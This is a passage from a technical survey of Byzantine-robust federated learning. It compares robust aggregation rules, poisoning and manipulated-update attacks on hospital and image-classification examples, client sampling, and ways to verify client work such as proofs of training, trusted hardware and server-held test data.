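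The four hospitals sent +0.10, +0.12, +0.08 and −0.40. With f = 1, mixing averages each update with its two nearest neighbours, so the first three all become 0.10 and the fourth becomes −0.07. The median of these is 0.10. Mixing makes the majority's updates more alike, but the fourth hospital has no influence on the result, even if it is an honest children's hospital. Bucketing in pairs would leave two averages, whose median is their midpoint, −0.025. This is the ordinary average of all four updates, so bucketing gives no protection in this small example if the fourth hospital is faulty.

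In the experiments of *Fixing by Mixing*, mixing consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did. Allouah and colleagues combined mixing with the trimmed mean to fit a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding one data point, and three faulty ones. Training succeeded under all three attacks described here and under a simpler one that reverses the sign of gradients. But a regression on seven points is an easy problem, and the CIFAR-10 results above show that mixing doesn't stop the small-shift attack on a harder one.

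### Treating similarity as a warning sign

In both the small-shift and the reversal attack, faulty clients gain support by sending the same vector. The rule that Ergisi and colleagues propose, called PRODIGY, therefore gives credit for being near other clients but deducts it for being suspiciously close to a few of them:

1. For each client, the server adds up the squared distances to the other clients, leaving out the f−1 nearest and the f farthest. The proximity score is 1 divided by this sum.
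2. It takes the client's update together with the f−1 nearest ones and divides their standard deviation by the length of their mean. This is the dissimilarity score.
3. It multiplies the two scores, sets the f lowest products to zero, and averages the updates using the products as weights.

In the CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, PRODIGY reached 55.9% accuracy under the small-shift attack on differing data, compared with 58.4% without an attack. The best of the other rules, centred clipping with mixing, reached 12.3%. Karimireddy and colleagues had strongly recommended centred clipping for practical use based on their MNIST results. On CIFAR-10, even with shared data, the reversal attack with a large ε reduced it to random guessing in the runs with one local step per round. Ergisi and colleagues used a different clipping limit, so tuning may partly explain this, but the result shows that a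 rule that does well on one dataset may fail on another.

PRODIGY's own results need the same caution. In these tests all f faulty clients send identical vectors, so the standard deviation in step 2 is zero, their scores are zero, and the rule removes them. Attackers who know the rule could add small differences to their messages. Ergisi and colleagues have not yet proved that the rule is robust, and they leave the search for better attacks to future work. They also note that the rule works best when the server has an accurate estimate of f.

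They did not test the mimic attack either. The formulas imply that if f faulty clients copy an honest client's update exactly, all f+1 identical updates get a dissimilarity score of zero, and the server discards the honest update along with the copies. An attacker could use this to exclude a client of his choice.

The worst measured results came from a crude attack in which each faulty client reverses the sign of its own gradient. The reversed gradients differ from one another, so they don't look like collusion. With momentum, differing client data and one local step per round, PRODIGY reached 38.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 52.5% for plain averaging. With ten local steps, PRODIGY reached 46.7% and plain averaging 64.0%. Ergisi and colleagues found that when honest clients' data differ this much, a reversed gradient can be closer to an honest update than another honest update is.

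### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object that most robust rules give equal weight to every client they keep. If the remaining clients hold few examples of some class, the model neglects it. Their method, FedLAW, adjusts the weights during training:

1. Clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
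2. Clients report their loss and gradient on the trial model.
3. The server raises the weight of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average and lowers the weight of clients that report a high loss.
4. It keeps only the s largest weights, limits each of them to a maximum, and updates the model with the result.

The tests used 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were faulty. When 40% of clients reversed their gradients and the data differed strongly between clients, FedLAW reached 59.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.2% for the best of the other rules. Its lead was larger, 70.5% to 62.2%, when the faulty clients used wrong labels and the data differed less. Under the small-shift attack, FedLAW did only about as well as the strongest existing rules.

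Each training step needs two exchanges with the clients instead of one, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster learning makes up for much of the extra communication. Their proof also requires that no faulty gradient be longer than the longest honest one. A server can approximate this condition by shortening long updates.

It is doubtful whether these weights protect unusual honest clients. A children's hospital among general hospitals would probably report a high loss and a gradient that disagrees with the average, and step 3 lowers its weight for both reasons. The experiments don't settle this, because they report average accuracy and the researchers gave each unusual mix of classes to a whole group of clients, so no client was the only one of its kind.

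### Artificial splits and small models

Nearly all these results depend on artificially divided data. Researchers take a centrally collected dataset and divide it among clients by label, often so sharply that a client holds only one or two classes. Real clients may differ less sharply, or in ways that a split by label doesn't reproduce.

FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, offers a partial answer because it comes already divided by writer. Clients differ in how they write more than in what they write. Ergisi and colleagues used 20 writers, six of them faulty, with ten local steps per round and no momentum:

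| Rule | No attack | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 87.9 | 5.4 |
| Median with mixing | 88.3 | 5.4 |
| Krum with mixing | 88.2 | 5.3 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 88.3 | 79.8 |
| PRODIGY | 87.9 | 82.9 |

The small-shift attack is just as destructive here, so it doesn't depend on artificial splits. With momentum and 30 of 100 writers faulty, PRODIGY reached 87.5% accuracy and no other rule exceeded 22.4%. Without an attack, all rules did as well as averaging, so the harm to honest clients is not visible here. Writers may resemble one another enough that a robust rule can safely ignore some of them. But average accuracy could again hide a loss for a few unusual writers, and the experiments included only writers with at least 350 samples, which excludes the clients with the least data.

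The models are also small, and the largest network in Ergisi and colleagues' tests has 1.7 million parameters. Larger models may not be easier to attack. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a model with enough parameters can fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training approaches the best model, which makes attacks easier to spot. They prove that training can reach the best model in that case if the honest gradients don't differ too much along the way and few enough clients are faulty.

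This would help the children's hospital if the model could tell from a record that the patient is a child. If two hospitals hold identical records with different outcomes, one model cannot fit both, however many parameters it has.

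## Experiments with faults weaker than Byzantine

To send the kind of updates used in the last section's attacks, an attacker on a phone has to break into the training software. A client can also send a wrong update with its software intact, for example when a hospital clerk swaps two labels or an employee keeps marking spam as legitimate mail. In this fault, which researchers call label poisoning, the client trains as prescribed but on data with wrong labels.

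Byzantine consensus protocols assume that any faulty participant may behave arbitrarily. This assumption reduces accuracy little in replication, because correct replicas agree exactly and a user loses nothing by ignoring a reply that differs. But robust aggregation rules can discard information from honest participants even when there is no attack. If most real faults are mild, protecting against arbitrary ones may hurt accuracy more than it helps.

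### Averaging against wrong labels

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared plain averaging with four robust rules when one of ten clients had wrong labels. Two of the rules were the trimmed mean and centred clipping. The third, FABA, repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average. The fourth, LFighter, was designed for label poisoning. It sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

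The poisoned client either relabeled each digit b as 9−b, so a 6 became a 3, or chose the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. The experiments used softmax regression (a simple classifier) and a small neural network for MNIST, and a larger network for CIFAR-10.

When all clients shared one data distribution, averaging was clearly the worst rule for the simple classifier, but it did about as well as the others for the networks. When each client held a single class, averaging was the best rule for all three models, although every rule fell short of the accuracy reached without an attack. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because only the poisoned client had examples of its class. With two or three poisoned clients, averaging was still generally the best rule in this setting.

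In a further experiment with the MNIST network, Peng and colleagues varied both the clients' data and the share of the poisoned client's labels that were wrong. A parameter β controls how similar the clients' mixes of digits are, and smaller values mean greater differences. Accuracies are in per cent:

| β | Wrong labels | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
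| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Averaging does best in all three rows where clients differ most. But with β = 0.1 and all labels wrong, it is 11 points behind FABA and LFighter, so the paper's title overstates the result.

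The title is also misleading about why averaging does better. With β = 0.01, averaging loses 9.5 points when all of the poisoned client's labels are flipped, and the trimmed mean loses only 7.5. But the trimmed mean is already 14.5 points behind when no labels are wrong. Averaging does better because it keeps the honest clients' information, not because it resists the attack better.

### Why a wrong label does limited damage

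In softmax regression, the gradient for one picture consists of one block per class. Each block is the picture times a multiplier, which is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the picture's label. Suppose the model is 90% sure that a picture shows a 3 and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other nine digits. If the label is 3, the multiplier for class 3 is −0.1 and the others are about 0.01. If the label is 6, the multiplier is 0.9 for class 3 and about −0.99 for class 6.

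The wrong label makes the gradient about 13 times as long. But every multiplier is between −1 and 1, and the gradient's length is at most about 1.41 times the picture's length, whatever the label. A client with wrong labels therefore cannot send anything close to the −9 that one faulty client used to take control of an average.

A robust rule can discard information the model needs. Suppose ten clients each hold pictures of a different digit, and one pixel is bright (value 1) in pictures of a 3 and dark (value 0) in all others. At the start of training, the model gives every digit a probability of 10%. For the parameter that links this pixel to class 3, the client with the 3s sends a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine send 0. The average is −0.09, so the server raises the parameter and the model starts to learn what a 3 looks like. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the −0.9 as an outlier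 and returns 0, so the parameter does not change.

Peng and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two distances. ξ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and A is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average. With averaging, the squared gradient of the honest loss falls to the order of (f/n)²·A², plus terms that vanish as training continues. With a robust rule, it falls to the order of ρ²·ξ², where ρ depends on the rule and on f/n. No algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee less than the order of

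(f/n)² · min(A², ξ²)

The proof again relies on two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

If A is at most of the same order as ξ, averaging has the best possible order. Peng and colleagues show that A meets this condition for softmax regression when every class belongs to a single client and all clients' pictures have similar brightness. When clients share a distribution, ξ is small but A need not be, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer averaging. This fits the results for the simple classifier.

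With A equal to ξ, and leaving out constant factors, the guaranteed errors are these multiples of ξ²:

| Rule | f/n = 10% | f/n = 30% | f/n = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.016 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| FABA | 0.02 | 9 | no guarantee |

These are upper bounds, so a rule may do better than its entry. The guarantee for averaging does not require an honest majority, because A limits how far poisoned clients can pull the average.

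The argument depends on the kind of model. If the hospitals predicted how many days a patient will stay, with the usual squared error, the gradient would grow in proportion to the error in the label. A clerk who typed 1,000,000 instead of 10 could then ruin the average. To restore the bound, the server would need to restrict labels to a plausible range or limit the length of updates.

### Arbitrary data and arbitrary updates

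Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, conclude that protection against Byzantine clients is not "an overkill" even if faulty clients can only corrupt their data. In their model, a poisoned client's records may contain anything, not just wrong labels, but the client must still compute its updates from them correctly.

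Their argument compares two limits. Even if faulty clients can only corrupt their data, no algorithm of the usual kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(f/n) · G²/μ

where G and μ are the measures of heterogeneity and curvature used above. The trimmed mean with client momentum achieves the same order against fully Byzantine clients. It also needs about as many training steps as the lower limit requires, provided that the loss curves about equally in all directions. An operator who plans for the weaker fault therefore cannot hope for a guarantee of a better order.

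This concerns only how the error grows with f/n and G. When 10% of clients are faulty, the formula for the trimmed mean's upper bound on error gives a value more than 100 times the lower limit. A method designed for milder faults could therefore still be much more accurate.

The result is consistent with that of Peng and colleagues, who allow only wrong labels and assume the resulting gradients are bounded. Averaging has no guarantee against the arbitrary records that Farhadkhani and colleagues consider.

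Farhadkhani and colleagues also study clients that are neither correct nor entirely faulty, which the consensus proofs leave out. Suppose that, besides f fully poisoned clients, every other client has b corrupted records among its m. The smallest error that can be guaranteed is then of the order of

(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one client's data. To achieve it, each client combines the gradients of its own records robustly before the server combines the clients' updates. The second term does not depend on how much clients differ. If 5% of all hospital records are wrong, it is therefore better for every hospital to have a few of them than for 5% of hospitals to have nothing else, as long as hospitals differ from one another more than patients within a hospital do.

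### Accuracy on new data

In that proof, honest clients draw fresh examples at every step, but real clients reuse the records they have. A model can fit those records well and still do badly on new ones. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine clients can widen this gap more than clients with poisoned data can.

Boudou and colleagues measure stability, meaning how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training record is replaced. If a single record can change the model a lot, its performance on the training data is a poor guide to its performance on new data. They analyse SMEA, a rule that averages the n−f updates that vary least. For bowl-shaped losses, poisoned data worsen stability by the order of f/(n−f). Byzantine clients worsen it by at least the order of √(f/(n−2f)) once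 they make up a third of all clients.

An example with 15 clients, five of them faulty, and a one-parameter model illustrates the proof. Five honest clients send 1 and five send −1, so the honest average is 0. The faulty clients send 2. SMEA keeps the ten updates that vary least, which are the five at 2 and the five at 1, and averages them to 1.5. If one record is replaced so that one honest client sends 0.99 instead of 1, the faulty clients notice and switch to a very large number. SMEA then discards their updates and the result is close to 0, so changing one record has changed the direction of training in every round.

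Clients with poisoned data can't do this. Their gradients are limited to 1 in this example, like everyone else's, and they have to choose their data before training starts, so they can't react to what other clients send.

Ignoring constants, the guaranteed gap between Byzantine and weaker faults is a factor of about 2 when a third of the clients are faulty, and about 3 when seven of 15 are. Nobody has proved whether the gap is a difference in order or only a constant factor when fewer than a third are faulty. In a simulation with 15 clients, Byzantine attacks were worse for every number of faulty clients from 1 to 7. But the simulation used the same artificial data as the proof, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

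### How many clients an attacker could control

Most of the attacks described so far required control of at least 10% of the clients, and some required almost half. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that these proportions are unrealistic for large systems. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone capable of this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

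They consider it realistic for up to 0.1% of clients to have poisoned data and up to 0.01% to send manipulated updates, which requires control of the device. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of compromised phones.

The tests simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round. Clients with poisoned data flipped their labels and added many extra mislabelled examples, because more of them produce a longer update. Clients that manipulated updates trained the model to do worse and scaled the result as far as the server's rule allowed. With plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues give these accuracies in their summary (Purchase is a dataset of shopping records):

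| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poisoned data | 0.01% manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

A later passage of the same study gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points for poisoned data and two for manipulated updates.

The last column needs more caution, because accuracy here means the highest the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attackers multiply their update by a number like 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model learns nothing more once the server has picked one such client. The figures therefore show the best accuracy reached before that happened. An operator could restore an earlier copy of the model, but the figures are not evidence that averaging withstands manipulated updates.

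The results for simple defences are more convincing. Norm-bounding, for example, shortens every update above a fixed length and then averages the updates. With up to 1% of clients faulty, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, and more elaborate rules did no better. Norm-bounding takes hardly more computation than averaging alone, whereas multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients manipulating updates, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm-bounding and was unaffected with multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

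Limiting the number of examples per client worked well against poisoned data. In the strongest attack on FEMNIST, each faulty client used 20,000 mislabelled examples, while honest clients held about 20. Even at 1,000 times the honest average, the loss on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible as long as no more than 1% of clients were faulty. The server can't observe how much data a client has, but the training software can enforce the limit because a client that only poisons its data does not tamper with the software.

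Later work supports parts of the 2021 study. Peng and colleagues found that averaging can cope with label poisoning at 10% to 30%, but only if clients' data differ strongly. By contrast, the 2025 attacks in the previous section defeated several robust rules with 30% of clients faulty. The 2021 study concerns fractions hundreds of times smaller, so these attacks do not refute it, but they show how much its conclusion depends on those fractions. The study also assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts, and it covers only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

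The argument from numbers also does not apply to hospitals, because if one of ten hospitals has swapped labels, 10% of the clients are faulty. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professional maintenance make deliberate manipulation unlikely among organisations. They report that data poisoning had no effect in that setting, even with plain averaging, but the bad records they consider come from an organisation's customers or patients. Their result does not cover a clerk who mislabels a whole hospital's data, and a contract will not prevent that mistake.

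### Rounds with a faulty majority

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness they found to client sampling. If 0.1% of a large population is faulty and the server draws 50 clients per round, about 95% of rounds contain no faulty client. If 0.01% is faulty, 99.5% of rounds contain none, but the chance of never drawing a faulty client over 1,000 rounds of training is still less than 1%.

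With larger fractions, sampling becomes a weakness, because a sample can contain far more faulty clients than its share. If the server draws 20 clients per round, the probability that at least ten are faulty, which leaves no honest majority, is as follows:

| Faulty share of the population | Probability per round | Expected number in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0007% | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.26% | 2.6 |
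| 30% | 4.8% | 48 |

A proof that requires f to be less than n/2 in every round therefore does not apply to such a run, even though 70% of the population is honest. If faulty clients can send arbitrary vectors, a single bad round can ruin the model. Consensus protocols do not have this problem when the same replicas take part every time.

The server also has to choose f for each sample. With 30% of the population faulty, a sample of 20 contains six faulty clients on average, but in 39% of rounds it contains more. Setting f to nine, the most a trimmed mean can handle, reduces failures to the 4.8% in the table, but the rule then keeps only two of the 20 values for each parameter.

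Larger samples greatly reduce the chance that faulty clients make up at least half of a round's sample. If 30% of all clients are faulty and the server samples 100 per round, this happens in only about 2 of every 100,000 rounds. But larger samples require more communication, which sampling is meant to reduce.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) avoids faulty majorities without enlarging the sample. The server stores every client's latest momentum and applies the robust rule to all n momenta in every round, not just those from sampled clients. The faulty share of the rule's inputs therefore always equals the faulty share of the whole population.

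Suppose the server samples each client with probability p. If mᵢ is the stored momentum of client i, gᵢ its new gradient and α a weight between 0 and 1, the method, called DeMoA, computes

- (1 − αp) · mᵢ + α · gᵢ for a sampled client,
- (1 − αp) · mᵢ for every other client.

With p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, old momentum fades by 5% per round, and each client adds half of its new gradient when it is sampled, which happens every ten rounds on average. Averaged over the random sampling, this equals ordinary momentum with a weight of αp. All stored vectors fade at the same rate, whether or not their clients are sampled, which avoids an extra source of noise.

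Otsuka and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients faulty and 10% sampled per round. DeMoA reached the best accuracy, including in some cases where existing methods failed. They also describe two approaches from 2024. Allouah and others calculate how many clients must take part in each round, but their approach requires too many to save much communication and has no remedy for a round with a faulty majority. The approach by Malinovsky and others tolerates such rounds but needs very large batches or full gradients, which are inefficient for deep learning.

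DeMoA sends no additional messages, but the server must store one momentum vector per client. For a model with a million parameters, that is about 4 megabytes per client, or 4 terabytes for a million clients. The server must also recognise returning clients, and each client must return often enough for its stored momentum to be useful. DeMoA therefore suits a consortium with stable membership better than a network of a billion phones.

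### The case for assuming the worst

A defence against a particular fault may fail when attackers find another. In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), for instance, clients with only correctly labelled data lowered accuracy by 8.98% under a robust rule, with at most 10% of clients compromised. A guarantee that covers only wrong labels does not apply to these clients. The Byzantine model includes them, along with software bugs, broken hardware and attacks that nobody has invented yet. A guarantee under this model keeps the harm from such faults within a known limit if its other assumptions hold, though it may not prevent harm entirely.

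Farhadkhani and colleagues' result strengthens this case, but Peng and colleagues' tests without wrong labels show how much the broader protection can reduce accuracy when clients' data differ.

Norm-bounding is a compromise, because it enforces the kind of bound that Peng and colleagues assume. If no honest update is longer than the cap τ, f faulty clients out of n can shift the average by at most 2τ·f/n, whatever they send. With τ = 1 and 0.1% of the sampled clients faulty, the shift is at most 0.002. With 30% faulty, it can reach 0.6, which may easily exceed the honest average late in training. A cap suits a large system that can keep the faulty share small, but it does not replace a robust rule where a third of the participants may be hostile.

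## What can be checked about a client's work

Without a client's data, a server in federated learning can't check an update the way a Bitcoin node checks a transaction, but it can still check parts of the client's work. The assumption that anyone can check a proposal combines three questions:

- Did the client run the prescribed program?
- Did it run the program on the data it had committed to?
- Are those data true?

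A client commits to data by publishing a short string computed from them. The string doesn't reveal the data, and the client can't later present different data that match it.

Suppose a hospital trains on 1,000 lung scans, and a clerk has swapped the labels "tumour" and "no tumour". The hospital commits to the scans and their wrong labels, then runs the prescribed training program on exactly that data.

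### Repeating the computation

The most direct check is to have several machines do the same work and compare the results. Gradient coding does this for training. One such method is DRACO, which Lingjiao Chen and others proposed in 2018. In its simplest form, the server does the following:

1. It divides the clients into groups of 2f+1.
2. It gives every client in a group the same examples.
3. It collects the gradients and accepts the one that most of the group sent.
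4. It adds up the accepted gradients from all groups.

With 15 clients, at most f = 2 of them faulty, there are three groups of five. At least three clients in each group are correct and send identical gradients, so the server gets exactly the model it would have trained without faults. Unlike Krum or the median, this method needs no assumption about how honest clients' data are distributed. But the clients do five times as much computation, and a hospital would have to send its scans to four others. The method also can't detect wrong labels, because all the correct clients in a group would compute the same wrong gradient from them.

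An auditor can reduce the extra work by repeating only a sample of the steps:

1. The client commits to its data and, during training, to the model after each step.
2. After training, the auditor picks some steps at random.
3. The client reveals the models and examples for those steps.
4. The auditor repeats the steps and compares the results with the commitments.

If a client falsifies 10% of its steps, 22 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one false step. But a client that can send arbitrary values needs only one false step to ruin its update, and 22 checks out of 1,000 steps have only a 2.2% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better at catching clients that skip work to save effort than clients that want to do damage.

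Rounding is another difficulty, because two types of processor may compute slightly different results from the same inputs. If the auditor tolerates small differences, the trainer can make small deliberate changes undetected, and these can be enough for an attack. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed that the trainer record its rounding decisions so that the auditor can reproduce them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, object that such methods still assume an outside auditor who can re-execute the training. That auditor also has to see the data. A hospital might show its data to a regulator, but probably not to the other clients.

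### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. For training, it works roughly as follows:

1. The client and the server agree on a training program and translate it into equations over whole numbers.
2. The client commits to its data.
3. It trains the model and keeps all intermediate values.
4. It uses them to compute a short proof that every equation holds.
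5. The server checks the proof without seeing the data.

Checking a client's work with a cryptographic proof requires trust in the cryptography, but no auditor or special hardware. Some proof systems also need a one-time setup. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses one such system, Groth16. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from its setup could forge proofs.

Checking a proof is cheap, but producing one is expensive. Most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, then designed proofs for networks with millions of parameters, partly by combining the proofs for different layers and training steps. Recent costs depend heavily on what the client has to prove:

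| What the proof covers | Model or dataset | Time to produce it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step (Kaizen, 2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| Training with differential privacy (2024) | CIFAR-10 | around 100 hours | Liang and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step | language model with a small trainable add-on | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Akgül and colleagues |
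| A finished model's score on chosen texts | language model, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| A finished model's score on chosen texts | language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

At 15 minutes per step, a client that takes ten local steps needs two and a half hours to prove one round, and more than 100 days for 1,000 rounds. Fine-tuning takes less time to prove because most of the model stays fixed. At the speeds that Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving ten steps takes three to five minutes, which would be practical for a hospital. These speeds are self-reported in a preprint. The method also replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. The last two rows do not cover training, and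 Liang and colleagues measured only the model's main operations.

As *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it, a valid proof guarantees only that the client knows some dataset from which the prescribed program produces the model. The client may have invented that dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed data are authentic and explicitly excludes attacks with forged data.

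A proof of training therefore limits a Byzantine client to poisoning its data. The client can no longer send an arbitrary vector, such as the −9 used to control an average. If it has to commit to its data before training starts, it also can't adapt them to what other clients send. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this may be enough to make plain averaging safe when the model is a simple classifier and only the labels are wrong. But Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that if the records can contain anything, the best possible guarantee is of the same order as for Byzantine clients.

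A proof can also cover how the client picks its examples. Akgül and colleagues make the client prove that it drew them by a prescribed rule. This would help against attacks like BadSampler, in which clients do harm through their choice of which correctly labelled examples to train on.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The server can then check the client's program as follows:

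1. The client's processor loads the training program and computes its hash.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. The program trains on the client's data and signs the update before it leaves the protected area.

*PoCoFL* (2026) cites several schemes that use such hardware for federated learning, including one designed to defend against Byzantine clients. The client can run ordinary training code without translating it into equations. Akgül and colleagues suggest using hardware when proofs require too much computation or are incomplete.

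The server now has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. This requirement is hard to meet in federated learning because the client owns the machine and can take its time attacking it. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from the protected areas of Intel chips. A client with such a key could sign updates as if they came from a program it never ran.

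Akgül and colleagues also warn that hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a client used. The approved program could hash its inputs and compare the result with the client's commitment, but the owner would still choose those inputs.

### A valid proof from wrong labels

The hospital with the swapped labels passes all of these checks. It commits to 1,000 scans and their wrong labels, trains as prescribed and produces a valid proof. The server accepts the proof and adds an update that trains the model to classify tumours as healthy. If the hospital had used trusted hardware, the signature would also be valid, and an auditor who repeated the steps would get the same results.

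A server that holds a few correctly labelled scans might notice the problem, because the hospital's update would make the model less accurate on those scans.

| Method | Confirms the program | Confirms the committed data | Tests whether the data are true | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition by 2f+1 clients | yes | yes | no | clients that share data |
| Repetition of sampled steps | with some probability | with some probability | no | an auditor who sees the data |
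| Proof of training | yes | yes | no | cryptography |
| Trusted hardware | yes | if the program checks them | no | the chip and its maker |
| Server's test data | no | no | indirectly | a clean, representative sample |

Blockchain developers call the same limit the oracle problem. Suppose a contract on a blockchain pays a farmer if it doesn't rain in June. The nodes can't observe the weather, so they rely on a reporting service, called an oracle. If the oracle reports "no rain", the ledger records the signed report. Every node can check the signature, but none can tell from the ledger whether it rained. Bitcoin payments avoid this problem because everything that makes a payment valid is in the ledger.

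A client's commitment, like the oracle's report, fixes what the hospital claimed about its patients but doesn't show whether the claim is true. A blockchain can use the median of reports from several weather services, much as Schneider suggested for sensors, because they all report on the same weather. A hospital's claim can't be checked this way because only that hospital has examined its patients. Its scanner could sign every image to prove where it came from, but a person adds the label. A second radiologist would have to look at the scans to check the labels.

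*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025) proposes to guard against manipulated inputs by giving honest participants some validated samples that attackers don't know about. This assumes someone can already tell who is honest. In other designs, committees of clients or paid validators score updates using their own data, which may also be wrong or unusual.

### Test data held by the server

The server can test an update without knowing how the client produced it. In Bant, a method that Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026) describe, the server keeps a small set of trial data and does the following in each round:

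1. For each client, it takes a trial step with that client's gradient alone.
2. It measures how much the step lowers the loss on the trial data.
3. It gives clients weights in proportion to these reductions and averages them with the previous round's weights.
4. It leaves out every gradient that raised the loss and updates the model with the rest.

Bant compares updates with the trial data instead of with one another, so it needs only one honest client, not an honest majority.

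Molodtsov and colleagues tested this on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server's trial data were 100 samples from a public collection. The table shows the model's F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A perfect score is 1. Zeno and FLTrust are earlier methods that also use data held by the server.

| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels, 3 of 5 faulty | Random updates, 3 of 5 | Reversal, 4 of 5 | Small shifts, 2 of 5 |
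|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Of these five methods, only Bant worked under every attack. Zeno and FLTrust also had server-held data but failed against most of the attacks, so such data alone are not enough.

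The test with four faulty hospitals is impressive, but it also shows how similar the hospitals must be. Only one of the five contributed honest updates, and its records were enough for a fairly good model. Including a children's hospital would have made the test harder.

Molodtsov and colleagues state the same assumption explicitly in their proof. Their error bound contains a term for the differences between honest clients' gradients, and this term does not shrink with more training or more trial data. The proof also requires the counterpart of B² to be at most 1/12, but B² was 1 in the regression example with two clients.

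Where training ends up depends on the trial data, and unrepresentative data can skew the result even if all four hospitals are honest. Suppose the best value of the age parameter is 0.60 for patients of the three general hospitals and 0.10 for the children. If the trial data come only from general hospitals, every update that lowers the parameter towards 0.10 raises the trial loss once the parameter is below 0.60. The children's hospital then gets no weight, and the parameter settles near 0.60. If 40% of the trial data are from children, matching their share of all patients, the trial loss is lowest at 0.40 and the parameter settles near that value. This assumes small steps and equally curved losses.

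Small samples easily miss rare patients. If one patient in 200 has a certain condition, a random sample of 100 contains no such patient 61% of the time. An update that helps only these patients then doesn't lower the trial loss, and the server may ignore it. The trial data can also miss a backdoor, because they don't contain the attacker's trigger.

Earlier methods of this kind handle differences between clients by assuming the server has a representative sample of everyone's data. Molodtsov and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and note that it undermines the privacy federated learning is supposed to provide. A clean dataset can remove the need for an honest majority if the clients are similar, or if someone can collect examples from every group the model is meant to serve. Otherwise, it protects the model from attackers by excluding the same unusual clients that robust rules exclude.

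### Comparing updates that the server may not see

A median, Krum and Bant all require the server to see each client's update, and these updates can leak private data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

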